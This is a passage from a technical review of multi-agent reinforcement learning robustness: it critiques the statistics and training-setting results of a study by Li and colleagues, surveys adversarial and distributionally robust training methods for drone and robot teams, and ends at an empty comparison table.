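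The rescaled scope figures may still be too high, because the correction does not remove the effect of the self-correlations. If the test compared pairs with the same scope against pairs with different scopes, all twelve self-correlations would fall in the same-scope group and raise its average. Suppose the other correlations averaged 0.5 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The twelve extra values of 1 alone would produce an $F$ of about 4.6, slightly above the reported robustness result. With a standard deviation of 0.14, $F$ would be about 7.0, the reported resilience result. The apparent effect of scope could therefore come entirely from comparing disturbances with themselves.

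However, thirteen disturbances, three algorithms and four environments also multiply to 156, or to 144 without the environment disturbance. The tests may therefore have used one value for each combination, such as a disturbance's average correlation with the others. This would explain both totals without double counting or including self-correlations in only one of the tests.

In that case the rescaling would not apply, but the tests would support the transfer claim less directly, because they would compare the average value for observation disturbances with the average for action disturbances. Whether those averages differ doesn't show whether the same teams do well under both types. Li and colleagues say they have released their code and results, so other researchers should be able to check which explanation is right.

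### Thirteen disturbances are a small sample

The correlations would not be independent even if each pair appeared only once. Every disturbance is in 12 pairs, so an oddity in one test, such as a badly trained adversary, can shift 12 correlations at once. Ordinary analysis of variance treats those shifts as independent evidence and so overstates the certainty of the result.

A permutation test would handle this better. The researcher measures the gap between same-scope and different-scope correlations, then shuffles the scope labels many times and measures the gap after each shuffle. If many of the shuffles produce an equally large gap, the original gap is probably due to chance.

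The 12 disturbances form six matched pairs, such as random sensor noise on one agent and random sensor noise on all agents. Swapping the labels within these pairs gives 64 arrangements, but only 32 different groupings, because reversing every label in an arrangement leaves the same disturbances together. The smallest possible $p$-value is therefore 1/32, or about 0.03. Six matched pairs cannot give strong evidence about scope in general, however many teams the study tested.

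The study's data could also show how consistent the effect is across tasks. A researcher could calculate the gap separately for each of the 18 tasks and count how often it has the same sign. This would also show whether scope matters more in a team of 38 inverters than in a pair of robot hands.

The evidence is weakest for the environment type because it comes from a single disturbance, so nobody can tell whether environment disturbances resemble one another more than they resemble the other types. Any low correlation between this disturbance and the others could also come from the test's worst-of-50 score and altered rewards.

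### Why "uncorrelated" is too strong

The study's own results make it unlikely that the types are truly uncorrelated. If two scores both closely follow a third, they must also be related to each other. Let $r_{CX}$ and $r_{CY}$ be the correlations of undisturbed performance with the scores under disturbances $X$ and $Y$. If all the correlations come from the same teams, then

$$r_{XY} \ge r_{CX}\,r_{CY} - \sqrt{(1-r_{CX}^2)(1-r_{CY}^2)}$$

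Robustness to changed environments has a correlation above 0.88 with undisturbed performance. Li and colleagues also describe the correlation as high for robustness to observation disturbances. If it were 0.8, the two kinds of robustness would have a correlation of at least 0.42 with each other. Their correlation must be positive as long as the one between observation robustness and undisturbed performance exceeds about 0.48. For resilience, the correlation with undisturbed performance is above 0.95 in changed environments, so a value of 0.8 under observation disturbances would give a lower limit of 0.57.

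However, this relationship could come entirely from general skill. Suppose two disturbed scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with undisturbed performance and 0.81 with each other. The partial correlation removes the part that undisturbed performance explains:

$$r_{XY\cdot C} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{CX}\,r_{CY}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CX}^2)(1-r_{CY}^2)}}$$

Here it is exactly zero, so among teams that perform equally well without disturbances, those that cope better with $X$ are no better at coping with $Y$. An operator who wants the highest output could still use one score to predict the other, even though a researcher would find no general ability to withstand faults. Li and colleagues define robustness as the return during a disturbance, so their correlations don't separate such an ability from good performance without disturbances.

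Differences between algorithms could have the opposite effect and hide a real relationship. MADDPG did better under action disturbances, and MAPPO and HAPPO under observation disturbances. In this invented example, three teams from each of two algorithms face both types:

| Algorithm | Scores with false readings | Scores with wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 40, 50, 60 | 70, 80, 90 |
| MAPPO | 70, 80, 90 | 40, 50, 60 |

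Within each algorithm, the team that copes best with false readings also copes best with wrong actions, and the correlation is 1, but across all six teams it is −0.54. If the Li study pooled its algorithms, the lower correlations between types could come largely from the difference between MADDPG and the other two. An engineer who has already chosen an algorithm would need the correlations for that algorithm alone.

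The abstract by Li and colleagues states that robustness and resilience "do not generalize" across disturbance types or agent scopes, then makes the weaker claim that policies robust to action noise on all agents may fail under observation noise on one.

The weaker form is well supported, since even with a correlation of 0.9, some teams can do well under one disturbance and badly under another. The abstract's example changes both the type and the scope, so it can't show which of the two matters.

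Li and colleagues also cite two trained defences that failed against disturbances absent from their training. Because those cases concern the effects of training, they don't show how ordinary teams' scores are related across disturbance types or agent scopes.

### What to test

The study's design suggests measuring five conditions separately: observation disturbances on one agent and on all agents, action disturbances on one agent and on all agents, and changes to the environment. The reasons for measuring them separately are stronger for some conditions than for others.

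| Recommendation | Evidence from the Li study | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Test observation and action disturbances separately | The type difference survives rescaling, and the better algorithm depends on the type | Moderate |
| Test changed environments separately | One disturbance, scored differently from the others | Weak |
| Test one agent and all agents separately | The scope difference probably does not survive rescaling | Weak |
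| Choose teams by undisturbed return if disturbances are mild | The link is close when little performance is lost, partly by arithmetic | Strong, once a test has shown that the disturbance is mild |
| Do not choose teams by undisturbed return alone if disturbances are severe | The link weakens as damage grows | Moderate to strong |

Weak evidence that two tests differ does not show that they are interchangeable. Disturbing one drone tests whether its partners can cope with an unreliable teammate, while disturbing every drone tests whether the team can cope when none of the drones are reliable. The tests also use different disturbance budgets, and in a large team the all-agent test produces many more errors. An engineer who expects both situations should test both, however strongly the results correlate.

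Guo and colleagues gave a similar reason for broad testing when they introduced MARLSafe, a robustness-testing framework. They argued that each existing attack tests only one aspect of a system, such as its states, actions or rewards, while a real attack could target any of them. This argument depends on which faults are possible, so it holds even if the scores are highly correlated.

Correlations are more useful for saving time when there are many candidate teams. An engineer could run all five tests on some of them and drop a test from the early rounds if it ranks the teams almost exactly as another does. Ten teams would be too few for this, because an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, and the two tests might be nearly interchangeable or only loosely related. The final choice should still go through all five tests, because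 a ranking doesn't show whether the best team is good enough.

None of the 13 disturbances combines types. A drone can usually correct a wrong move as long as its sensors show where it is. But a gust can shake the sensors and push the drone off course at the same moment, and a team that copes with each problem separately may not cope with both. An engineer who expects faults to occur together would need to add a combined test.

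## Training settings that change robustness and resilience

Li and colleagues changed their 15 training settings one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, a single setting had a larger effect than switching between MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO ($p < 0.001$). An engineer whose drone team copes badly with faults may therefore be able to improve it by changing a training setting instead of the algorithm.

That comparison depends on which settings the researchers tried. Extreme learning rates can ruin training, and even more extreme values would have made the settings look more important. The test also measures variation whether performance rises or falls, so it doesn't show that a better setting gains more than a better algorithm, although the appendix describes the result that way. But the result is a good reason to try different settings before giving up on an algorithm.

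### Settings for the critic

**Learning rate.** Each update moves the actor's parameters $\theta$ and the critic's parameters $w$ by a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g_{\text{actor}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \beta\, g_{\text{critic}}$$

Here $g_{\text{actor}}$ and $g_{\text{critic}}$ are the gradients, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are the learning rates, both 0.0005 by default in the study. The critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing. If it learns too slowly, the actor is trained on estimates that reflect how the drones flew some time ago. Two-timescale learning gives the critic a higher learning rate than the actor, so its estimates nearly catch up before the policy changes much further.

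According to *A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020), the classical convergence proofs need the ratio of the two step sizes to grow without limit. Li and colleagues instead used fixed learning rates. A newer proof by Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, covers fixed step sizes. One term in their error bound is

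$$d = \frac{40 L^2 \eta^2}{\mu^2 \beta^2}$$

where $L$ limits how far the ideal critic shifts when the policy changes, and $\mu$ describes how sharply the critic's loss rises away from its minimum. Raising $\beta$ tenfold divides this term by 100. The proof also sets an upper limit on $\beta$, so a faster critic isn't always better. It covers a single learner under strict assumptions, and Su and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to neural networks in general.

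**Generalised advantage estimation (GAE).** Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, estimate an action's advantage from the critic's errors over the following steps:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

$V$ is the critic's estimate of a state's value, and $\lambda$ controls how much later errors count. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is noisy, but an inaccurate critic doesn't bias the actor's gradient. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce the noise but allow the critic's mistakes to bias the gradient. The study's default is 0.95.

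Suppose the critic correctly values a drone's state at 8 points. Climbing eventually earns 10, so its advantage is 2, but the critic wrongly values every state on the way at 5. Without discounting, the first temporal-difference error is 5 − 8 = −3 and the last is 10 − 5 = +5. If the reward arrives one step later, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives −3 + 0.95 × 5 = 1.75, which is nearly right. If it arrives 20 steps later, GAE gives −3 + 0.95²⁰ × 5 = −1.2, and the actor learns to avoid a good action.

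This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that GAE does poorly because sparse and variable rewards amplify the critic's errors. They support it by comparing reward curves from a robot-hand task and a simulated walking robot, but they don't measure the critic's errors. They also don't specify which estimate replaces GAE when it is off. If the replacement is the $\lambda = 1$ version, a $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1 may work better than either.

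**PopArt.** Returns can range from fractions of a point to thousands, which makes them hard for one network to learn. PopArt, from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), trains the critic on rescaled targets:

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the original target, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a running shift and scale. Whenever $\mu$ or $\sigma$ changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stay the same. For example, to predict 150, the last layer must output 1 when $\mu = 100$ and $\sigma = 50$, but −0.5 when $\mu = 200$ and $\sigma = 100$.

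Li and colleagues suggest that this is unnecessary when rewards have a stable scale. Adam, a common optimiser, may also serve part of the same purpose, since *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that it seemed to neutralise many of the differences in scale in experiments on Atari games. The study's comparison of training with and without PopArt could also partly reflect the loss function. Its critic uses a Huber loss, which limits the influence of errors larger than 10. Normalised errors should rarely be that large, but with PopArt off, errors are in the original units and may be.

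### Settings for the policy networks

**Leaky ReLU.** An activation function turns a neuron's weighted input $x$ into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs $\max(0, x)$. If $x$ is negative for every training input, the neuron's output and gradient are always zero, so it stops learning. Leaky ReLU outputs $\max(cx, x)$, where $c$ is a small number such as 0.01, so the neuron still learns slowly when $x$ is negative.

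Such a "dead" neuron could become active during a fault. If its input is −0.3 throughout training and a false reading shifts it to 0.2, the neuron outputs a signal that training never corrected. Li and colleagues give this as the reason Leaky ReLU improves robustness, but they don't report how many neurons were dead or whether faults activated them.

**Parameter sharing.** Sharing one network effectively multiplies the training batch by the number of matching agents, according to *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025). A team of 38 inverters would get 38 times as much data for its network. But the agents also share the network's weaknesses, so a false reading that misleads one drone will mislead any other drone in the same situation.

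The Li study compares only full network sharing with no sharing, but there are options in between. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes measuring how much the agents differ during training and regularly regrouping them so that only similar agents share a network.

**Exploration.** The entropy bonus in MAPPO and HAPPO is $\alpha H$, where

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\ln \pi(a \mid o)$$

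is larger when the action probabilities are more even. For two actions, $H$ is 0.69 at 50/50 and 0.06 at 99/1. The coefficient $\alpha$ is 0.01 by default, and the study tried values up to 0.1. For MADDPG's action noise, the highest tested scale was 1, ten times the default.

Studies outside MARL suggest that an entropy bonus can help against faults, but a larger bonus doesn't always help more. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) found that the bonus keeps a policy's most likely path away from constraints, which leaves a margin for wrong actions. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested observation noise on two chaotic systems. Raising the entropy coefficient to an intermediate value improved robustness in both. Raising it further continued to improve robustness in one system but reduced it in the other.

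**Early stopping.** Most MARL software deploys the policy from the end of training. Li and colleagues instead evaluate the team periodically and save the version with the highest sum of undisturbed return, robustness and resilience. Despite the name, training doesn't have to stop early.

### The one-at-a-time results

Li and colleagues used paired $t$-tests, which compare two settings within matched cases:

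$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, $s$ is its standard deviation and $n$ is the number of pairs. All seven results below have $p < 0.001$. The last two columns are calculated from the reported values.

| Better choice | Reported $t$ | Cases in which it would help | $t$ if each task counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic learns faster than the actor | 10.02 | 78% | 3.34 |
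| GAE off (MAPPO, HAPPO) | 7.44 | 76% | 3.04 |
| No parameter sharing | 7.01 | 71% | 2.34 |
| More exploration (MAPPO, HAPPO) | 6.64 | 74% | 2.71 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | 6.31 | 69% | 2.10 |
| Early stopping | 6.16 | 69% | 2.05 |
| PopArt off (MAPPO, HAPPO) | 4.84 | 68% | 1.98 |

The percentages assume that the differences follow a normal distribution. They show that even a very small $p$-value doesn't make a setting reliable. Leaky ReLU, for instance, would worsen results in almost a third of cases.

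The degrees of freedom imply 162 pairs for settings that apply to every algorithm and 108 for those specific to MAPPO and HAPPO. This matches 18 tasks times the number of algorithms times three measures (undisturbed return, robustness and resilience). These pairs aren't independent, because a setting that helps a team learn will usually raise all three measures. In the most extreme case, all the results within a task would rise and fall together, leaving only 18 independent values. Reaching $p < 0.05$ would then require a $t$ of 2.11, which Leaky ReLU, early stopping and PopArt would narrowly miss. The strength of the evidence lies between the two columns of $t$-values.

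Another problem with the parameter-sharing result is that the reported figure implies 162 pairs, when the test should have 108 because HAPPO doesn't support sharing. The paper is also inconsistent about where sharing hurts. The main text lists traffic control as an environment whose agents need different strategies, but the appendix describes the traffic agents as alike and reports that sharing helps them.

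Li and colleagues found no generally best setting for the actor's learning rate, network size, discount factor, initialisation method or use of memory in the network, as was also the case for MADDPG's exploration noise.

### Different tasks, different answers

GAE, PopArt and parameter sharing are standard practice, so Li and colleagues checked their results on three common benchmarks. They trained MAPPO with all three features on, then switched each one off. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

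| Task | All on | GAE off | PopArt off | Sharing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world: speaker and listener | −11.48 | −11.39 | −11.39 | −11.40 |
| Particle world: covering landmarks | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| StarCraft: 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft: 2s3z | 28.74 | 28.07 | 28.80 | 25.21 |
| MuJoCo: Ant-4x2 | 12,256 | 8,253 | 8,716 | 17,261 |
| MuJoCo: HalfCheetah-6x1 | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

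Without parameter sharing, the return falls by 38 per cent in 3m, where three identical marines fight as a team and can use the same tactics. It rises by 41 per cent in Ant-4x2, where four agents each control two joints of a walking robot and the joints have different jobs.

Switching GAE off reduces the return by a third in Ant-4x2 and by two thirds in HalfCheetah-6x1, so the study's general advice to leave it off doesn't suit these tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' dense, predictable rewards, which make values easier for the critic to estimate. PopArt also helps in both tasks and apparently in the landmark task, but the difference there is smaller, and it's hard to tell whether it is real without a measure of the spread between runs.

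The table seems to contain only returns from undisturbed runs. It shows that the best settings for learning depend on the task, but an engineer can't use it to predict which settings would help with a sensor fault.

### When settings are combined

A team needs a full set of choices, and settings that help separately may not help together. Li and colleagues selected the best combination for each task and used a regression to study how its parts contributed:

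$$j \approx \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Here $j$ is the percentage gain from the whole combination, $h_i$ is the gain from setting $i$ when used alone, and $w_i$ is that setting's regression weight. A weight of 1 means each percentage point gained alone goes with one extra point in the combination. The weights below cover all three measures together.

| Setting | Advice from the one-at-a-time tests | Weight |
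|---|---|---|
| PopArt off | Use it | 2.05 |
| Parameter sharing on | Use it only for similar agents | 0.89 |
| Critic learning rate ten times higher | Use it | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Use it | −0.24 |
| GAE off | Use it | −0.57 |
| Entropy coefficient of 0.1 | Use it | −0.66 |

A negative weight seems to mean that the setting does harm, but it doesn't. In this invented example, the best combinations for two tasks both include a faster critic, and only the first includes Leaky ReLU:

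| Task | Gain from faster critic alone | Gain from Leaky ReLU alone | Gain from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Second | 20% | Not selected, so 0 | 20% |

The weights that fit both rows are 1 for the faster critic and −0.2 for Leaky ReLU. But nobody tested the first task's combination without Leaky ReLU. Without it, the combined gain might have been even smaller, and the two tasks may differ for other reasons.

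The example assumes that a setting counts as zero when it isn't in the combination. The paper doesn't confirm this, but it would explain why MADDPG's largest noise setting, which was probably never selected, has a weight of exactly 0 for every measure.

Positive weights also need careful interpretation. The 0.89 for parameter sharing means that where sharing helped, it tended to keep helping when combined with other settings. This doesn't rule out that sharing did harm on average. The 2.05 for PopArt is harder to interpret because it is higher than the separate weights for undisturbed return (0.67), robustness (1.66) and resilience (1.10), which suggests that the regression did not fully separate the effects of different settings.

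The negative weight for "GAE off" could come from its overlap with the faster critic. A faster critic makes fewer errors, and switching GAE off reduces the harm from those errors, so switching it off helps less when the critic is already faster. The mathematics of Su and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, because the term that carries critic error into the actor's updates disappears when $\lambda = 1$.

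The regression therefore doesn't refute the advice on Leaky ReLU and GAE, but it doesn't support including them in every combination. The appendix's summary of the combined results leaves both out. A direct test would remove one setting at a time from each combination and retrain the team.

### Gains that selection builds in

Early stopping improved undisturbed return by 2.85 per cent, robustness by 13.62 per cent and resilience by 2.48 per cent. Part of this gain is automatic because the final version of the team is one of the candidates, so the saved version can't have a lower sum than the final one on the evaluations used to choose it.

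Choosing the saved version with the highest score makes the gain look larger, because that score is partly luck. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, and random variation between evaluations has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will on average be 7.7 points above that version's true level. If the reported gain comes from the same evaluations, it includes those points. A fresh evaluation would remove them, but the chosen version would still benefit from having been selected for the same kinds of disturbance.

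The same concern applies to the study's largest gains. For each task, Li and colleagues chose the settings that maximised the combined score, then reported average gains of 52.60 per cent in undisturbed return, 34.78 per cent in robustness and 60.34 per cent in resilience. They don't say how they searched the combinations of settings or whether the final scores came from new training runs. If 23 versions of MAPPO were equally good and each five-run average had a standard error of 9 points, the highest-scoring version would appear about 17 points better than it was, by chance.

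The baseline is also weak because it uses the same default settings for all 18 tasks. Tuning the settings for each task on undisturbed return alone would probably raise robustness too, since a team that flies better has more performance to keep during a fault. The study doesn't compare this kind of tuning with tuning that includes disturbances, so its figures don't show how much an engineer gains by including them.

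The paper's strongest evidence that training settings matter comes from a test with ERNIE, a training method that discourages a policy from changing its actions sharply when its observations change slightly. Li and colleagues trained ERNIE teams with the default settings and with the settings they had already selected. The selected settings raised return without disturbances by 89.43 per cent, robustness by 65.83 per cent and resilience by 82.96 per cent.

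These teams were newly trained, so lucky runs in the original search can't explain the whole gain. But the tasks and underlying algorithms were the same, and the disturbances apparently were too. If a discount factor suits an 80-step robot-hand task better than the default does, it will probably suit ERNIE on that task as well. The result is good evidence that the settings carry over to another training method, but it doesn't show that they carry over to new tasks or faults.

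### A test with held-out disturbances

A fairer test would keep some disturbances out of the selection. For each task, the researchers would compare three sets of settings:

1. The defaults.
2. The settings with the best undisturbed return.
3. The settings with the best sum of undisturbed return, robustness and resilience, using observation disturbances only.

The second and third searches would get the same number of training runs. The researchers would then retrain agents with the selected settings and new seeds, and test them with action disturbances and changed environments. They would also do the reverse, selecting settings under action disturbances and testing with false readings.

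Suppose the second set gains 20 per cent over the defaults on the held-out disturbances. If the third gains 21 per cent, testing with false readings during selection added almost nothing beyond ordinary tuning. If it gains 35 per cent, that would be direct evidence that selecting for one disturbance type helps with another.

The same approach works for early stopping. Each training run would save two versions, one with the best undisturbed return and one with the best sum, and the researchers would test both under the held-out disturbances. To check whether settings carry over to new tasks, they could choose the settings on five quadrotor tasks and test them on the sixth.

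The released data may allow a rough version without new training. A researcher could use three seeds' scores under observation disturbances to pick the best single setting, then check that setting's scores on the other two seeds under action disturbances.

### Which settings to try first

A higher learning rate for the critic is the best first change. It has the strongest test result, a positive weight in the combinations and some theoretical support. Lowering the actor's rate would also change the ratio between the two rates, but a slower actor may not finish learning in the time available.

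Saving several versions of the team during training is also worthwhile because it needs no extra training runs. The engineer should select a version using one set of disturbances and test it on another. Leaky ReLU is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Parameter sharing, GAE, PopArt and exploration need tuning for each task. Identical hardware isn't enough to decide whether agents should share parameters. Li and colleagues class the quadrotors as heterogeneous because of their specialised roles. It makes sense to try GAE with $\lambda$ closer to 1 before switching it off, especially if rewards arrive late.

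The discount factor also needs tuning. Values of 0.9 and 0.95 had weights of 1.32 and 1.50 in the combinations. Li and colleagues found these values particularly effective in the short robot-hand and voltage tasks, while higher values suited the much longer traffic and quadrotor tasks.

Some useful settings may lie outside the 15 in the study. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Actor-Critic*, ran over 33,000 experiments on a pump controller from a water treatment plant. Gaussian action distributions, a common default, were among the least reliable choices when the actor learned by following the critic's gradient through its sampled actions. Distributions bounded to the permitted actions worked across a wide range of settings when combined with adaptive update schedules. The task had one agent and no changing state, so the result may not hold for a drone team. But a drone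 motor's thrust also has fixed limits, and a bounded distribution would be simple to test.

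## Training against disturbances, and what it protects against

The teams in this section trained against disturbances, unlike those used to calculate the Li study's correlations. Several research groups have developed methods for this since 2019. The methods differ mainly in whether they disturb a partner's actions, a sensor reading, the links between agents or the environment itself during training.

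### Planning for a partner that fails

In this invented example, two drones have to move a load. Drone 1 can share the weight with drone 2 or carry the load alone, and drone 2 can help or let go. The table gives the team's score.

| | Drone 2 helps | Drone 2 lets go |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 shares the load | 10 | 0 |
| Drone 1 carries it alone | 6 | 5 |

If nothing goes wrong, the best joint action is for drone 1 to share the load and drone 2 to help. A minimax policy instead picks the action with the best worst-case score. Sharing can score 0 and carrying alone scores at least 5, so drone 1 carries the load alone. When drone 2 is working properly, the team therefore scores 4 points less than it would by sharing the load.

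The better choice depends on the probability $p$ that drone 2 fails and lets go. Sharing earns $10(1-p)$ on average and carrying alone earns $6(1-p)+5p$, so sharing is better until $p$ reaches 4/9, or about 44 per cent. If drone 2 fails 10 per cent of the time, sharing averages 9 points and carrying alone averages 5.9.

M3DDPG (2019), a minimax version of MADDPG, applies the same idea to continuous actions. As *ROMAX* (2021) describes it, each agent $i$ solves

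$$\max_{\theta_i}\;\min_{a_{-i}\in\mathcal{B}_{-i}} Q_i(o, a_i, a_{-i}), \qquad a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of its actor $\mu_i$, $a_{-i}$ are its partners' actions and $\mathcal{B}_{-i}$ is the set of actions they might take. Finding the exact minimum is usually intractable, so M3DDPG starts from the partners' current actions and takes one gradient step in the direction that lowers $Q_i$.

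*ROMAX* points out that this gradient step finds only a locally bad action. Suppose drone 2 hovers a metre to the left of a wall, and drifting further left slightly lowers the team's score. The gradient step then moves drone 2 left, away from the wall, so drone 1 never trains with a partner that hits the wall.

Two other papers questioned the method's value for cooperative teams. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) found the minimax objective too pessimistic for fully cooperative tasks, and *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) described its improvements as limited to adversarial tasks. A likely reason is that every agent treats all its partners as opponents at once, and real teams rarely fail that way.

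### Working out which partner is faulty

Drone 1 could do better if it knew whether drone 2 was healthy. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* builds this idea into a method called EIR-MAPPO. A Byzantine failure is one in which a component may do anything at all and the others don't know which component it is. In each episode, every agent has a hidden type $\theta^i$, 1 if it is faulty and 0 if it is healthy, and at most one agent is faulty. The team's objective is

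$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid H)}\Big[\min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s)\Big]$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the faulty agent's policy and $p(\theta \mid H)$ is an agent's belief about the types, given its history $H$.

Suppose drone 1 begins with a 10 per cent belief that drone 2 is faulty. Drone 2 then makes an odd turn, which a healthy drone makes on 5 per cent of steps and a faulty one on 60 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the belief rises to

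$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 0.57$$

This belief is above 44 per cent, so drone 1 should now carry the load alone. A normal move would have lowered the belief to about 4 per cent. If drone 1 could always identify the fault before choosing, the team would average 9.5 points, compared with 9 for always sharing.

Updating the belief exactly requires the other agents' policies, which a deployed agent doesn't have. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a network to estimate the belief from the agent's history, using the true types from the simulator as labels. A learned adversary controls the faulty agent and updates faster than the team, so the team trains against something close to the worst case.

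The paper proves that, as time goes to infinity, this policy does at least as well as one that never updates its belief. A real episode may end too soon for this guarantee to apply, and if a fault first appears at the critical moment, the agents have no earlier evidence to use.

### Smoother reactions to false readings

ERNIE works on the policy's sensitivity to its own sensors. It adds a penalty to the training of each agent $k$:

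$$R(o_k;\theta_k) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k+\delta),\, \pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is a small error in the reading $o_k$, and $D$ measures how much that error changes the action probabilities. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the penalty is almost the same quantity that a greedy observation disturbance maximises, so ERNIE should do especially well when tested against this disturbance.

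The drawback of smoothness is that a drone can't ignore a false shift of 10 centimetres and still react sharply to a real one. But smoothness may also help with a partner's mistakes. When a partner strays slightly out of place, its teammates' observations change, and smoother policies react less to that change.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) introduces ERNIE and reports that it improves robustness to observation noise, changed dynamics and malicious actions. The paper also adapts the method to mean-field learning, an approximation that makes very large teams manageable.

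### Stronger attackers in training

A team that trains against one attacker may learn an answer to that attacker alone. ROMANCE (2023) evolves a varied population instead. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the attackers' loss as

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_{\text{opt}}(\phi_j) - \alpha L_{\text{div}}(\phi)$$

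Here, $\phi_j$ are the parameters of attacker $j$, and $n$ is the number of attackers. Reducing $L_{\text{opt}}$ lowers the team's return, $L_{\text{div}}$ rewards differences between attackers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two attackers that behave identically and 0.69 for two that never choose the same action.

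The Wolfpack attack adds coordination over time. It changes one agent's action, then targets further agents, such as those whose policies changed most in response. If drone 2 turns to help drone 1, drone 2 is likely to be attacked next. The attack uses a model of the environment to find the steps at which it would do the most damage. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams trained against this attack outperformed other robust teams, both with and without attacks, in a comparison using VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' individual values.

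Lee and colleagues argue that such attacks concentrate on lowering the team's value and so miss failures of coordination. Their own training method tries to cut the links between agents. It splits the team at random into two groups at the start of each episode, with at most half the agents in the smaller group. It then measures how much one group influences the other by the conditional mutual information:

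$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

$H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, so this is how much knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. The mutual information between two drones' turns is 0.69 if they turn left or right at random but always together, and 0 if they turn independently.

The attack has two parts. The first sets to zero the observation features that carry the most information about the other group. In a battle with eight marines, a marine separated from the other seven loses 35 of its 80 features. The second sometimes replaces the smaller group's actions with those that reveal least about what the larger group is doing, which in StarCraft often means retreating. Once the team wins at least 80 per cent of the time, the maximum probability of an action attack rises by a tenth.

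### Planning for a different environment

In the robust Markov games described earlier, agents plan for the worst environment in a set. This is difficult to combine with value factorisation because the environment that is worst for one agent may not be worst for the team. If each agent plans for its own worst case, their actions may be poorly coordinated.

Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, solve this by making all the agents plan for whichever environment in a set of possible environments is worst for the team. If the real environment is in that set, the team's true value is at least as high as the robust value, which is its value in the worst environment.

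One version assumes that anything may happen with probability $\rho$. The value network then trains towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,Q(\mathbf{h}',\bar{\mathbf{a}}')$$

where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the next joint history and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}'$ is the best joint action there. A second version, based on total variation, counts the best share $\rho$ of outcomes as worth nothing. Suppose the next situation is worth 10 points with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise, an average of 5.5. With $\rho = 0.1$, the first version values it at 4.95 and the second at 4.5.

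The first formula is identical to ordinary training with a lower discount factor. In the study's heating task $\gamma$ is about 0.997, and a $\rho$ of 0.1 would lower it to 0.897. This would shorten the planning horizon from roughly 300 steps to 10, so some of the gains could come from easier learning over a shorter horizon.

Both formulas also assume that the worst possible outcome is worth zero. But in the heating task, no reward is above zero, so zero is the best possible value. Unless the software shifts the rewards before training, neither formula accounts for the worst case in that task.

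In the heating task, each agent controls one zone of a building. Qu and colleagues trained teams on data from Tucson and tested them on New York's climate in a different season. Scores closer to 1 are better. QTRAN is a factorisation method that places fewer restrictions on how the agents' values are combined.

| Factorisation | Ordinary training | Robust, total variation | Robust, probability $\rho$ |
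|---|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.551 |
| QMIX | 0.478 | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.733 | 0.682 |

Qu and colleagues describe the gains as 10 to 40 per cent, but three of the six are below 10. Over five training runs, VDN's gain with total variation is about three standard errors, while QMIX's is less than one. A rival method that trained on five cities scored 0.624 with VDN, but it did worse than ordinary training when used with QMIX and QTRAN, so training on more climates did not always help agents cope with a new one.

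### Where the tests have gaps

The table lists each method against the five conditions from the Li study. "Trained" marks the conditions that a method's training included. "Helped" means the team did better than the ordinary teams in the same test, and a dash marks a missing entry.

| Method | False readings, one agent at a time | False readings, all agents | Wrong actions, some agents | Wrong actions, all agents | Changed environment |
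|---|---|---|---|---|---|
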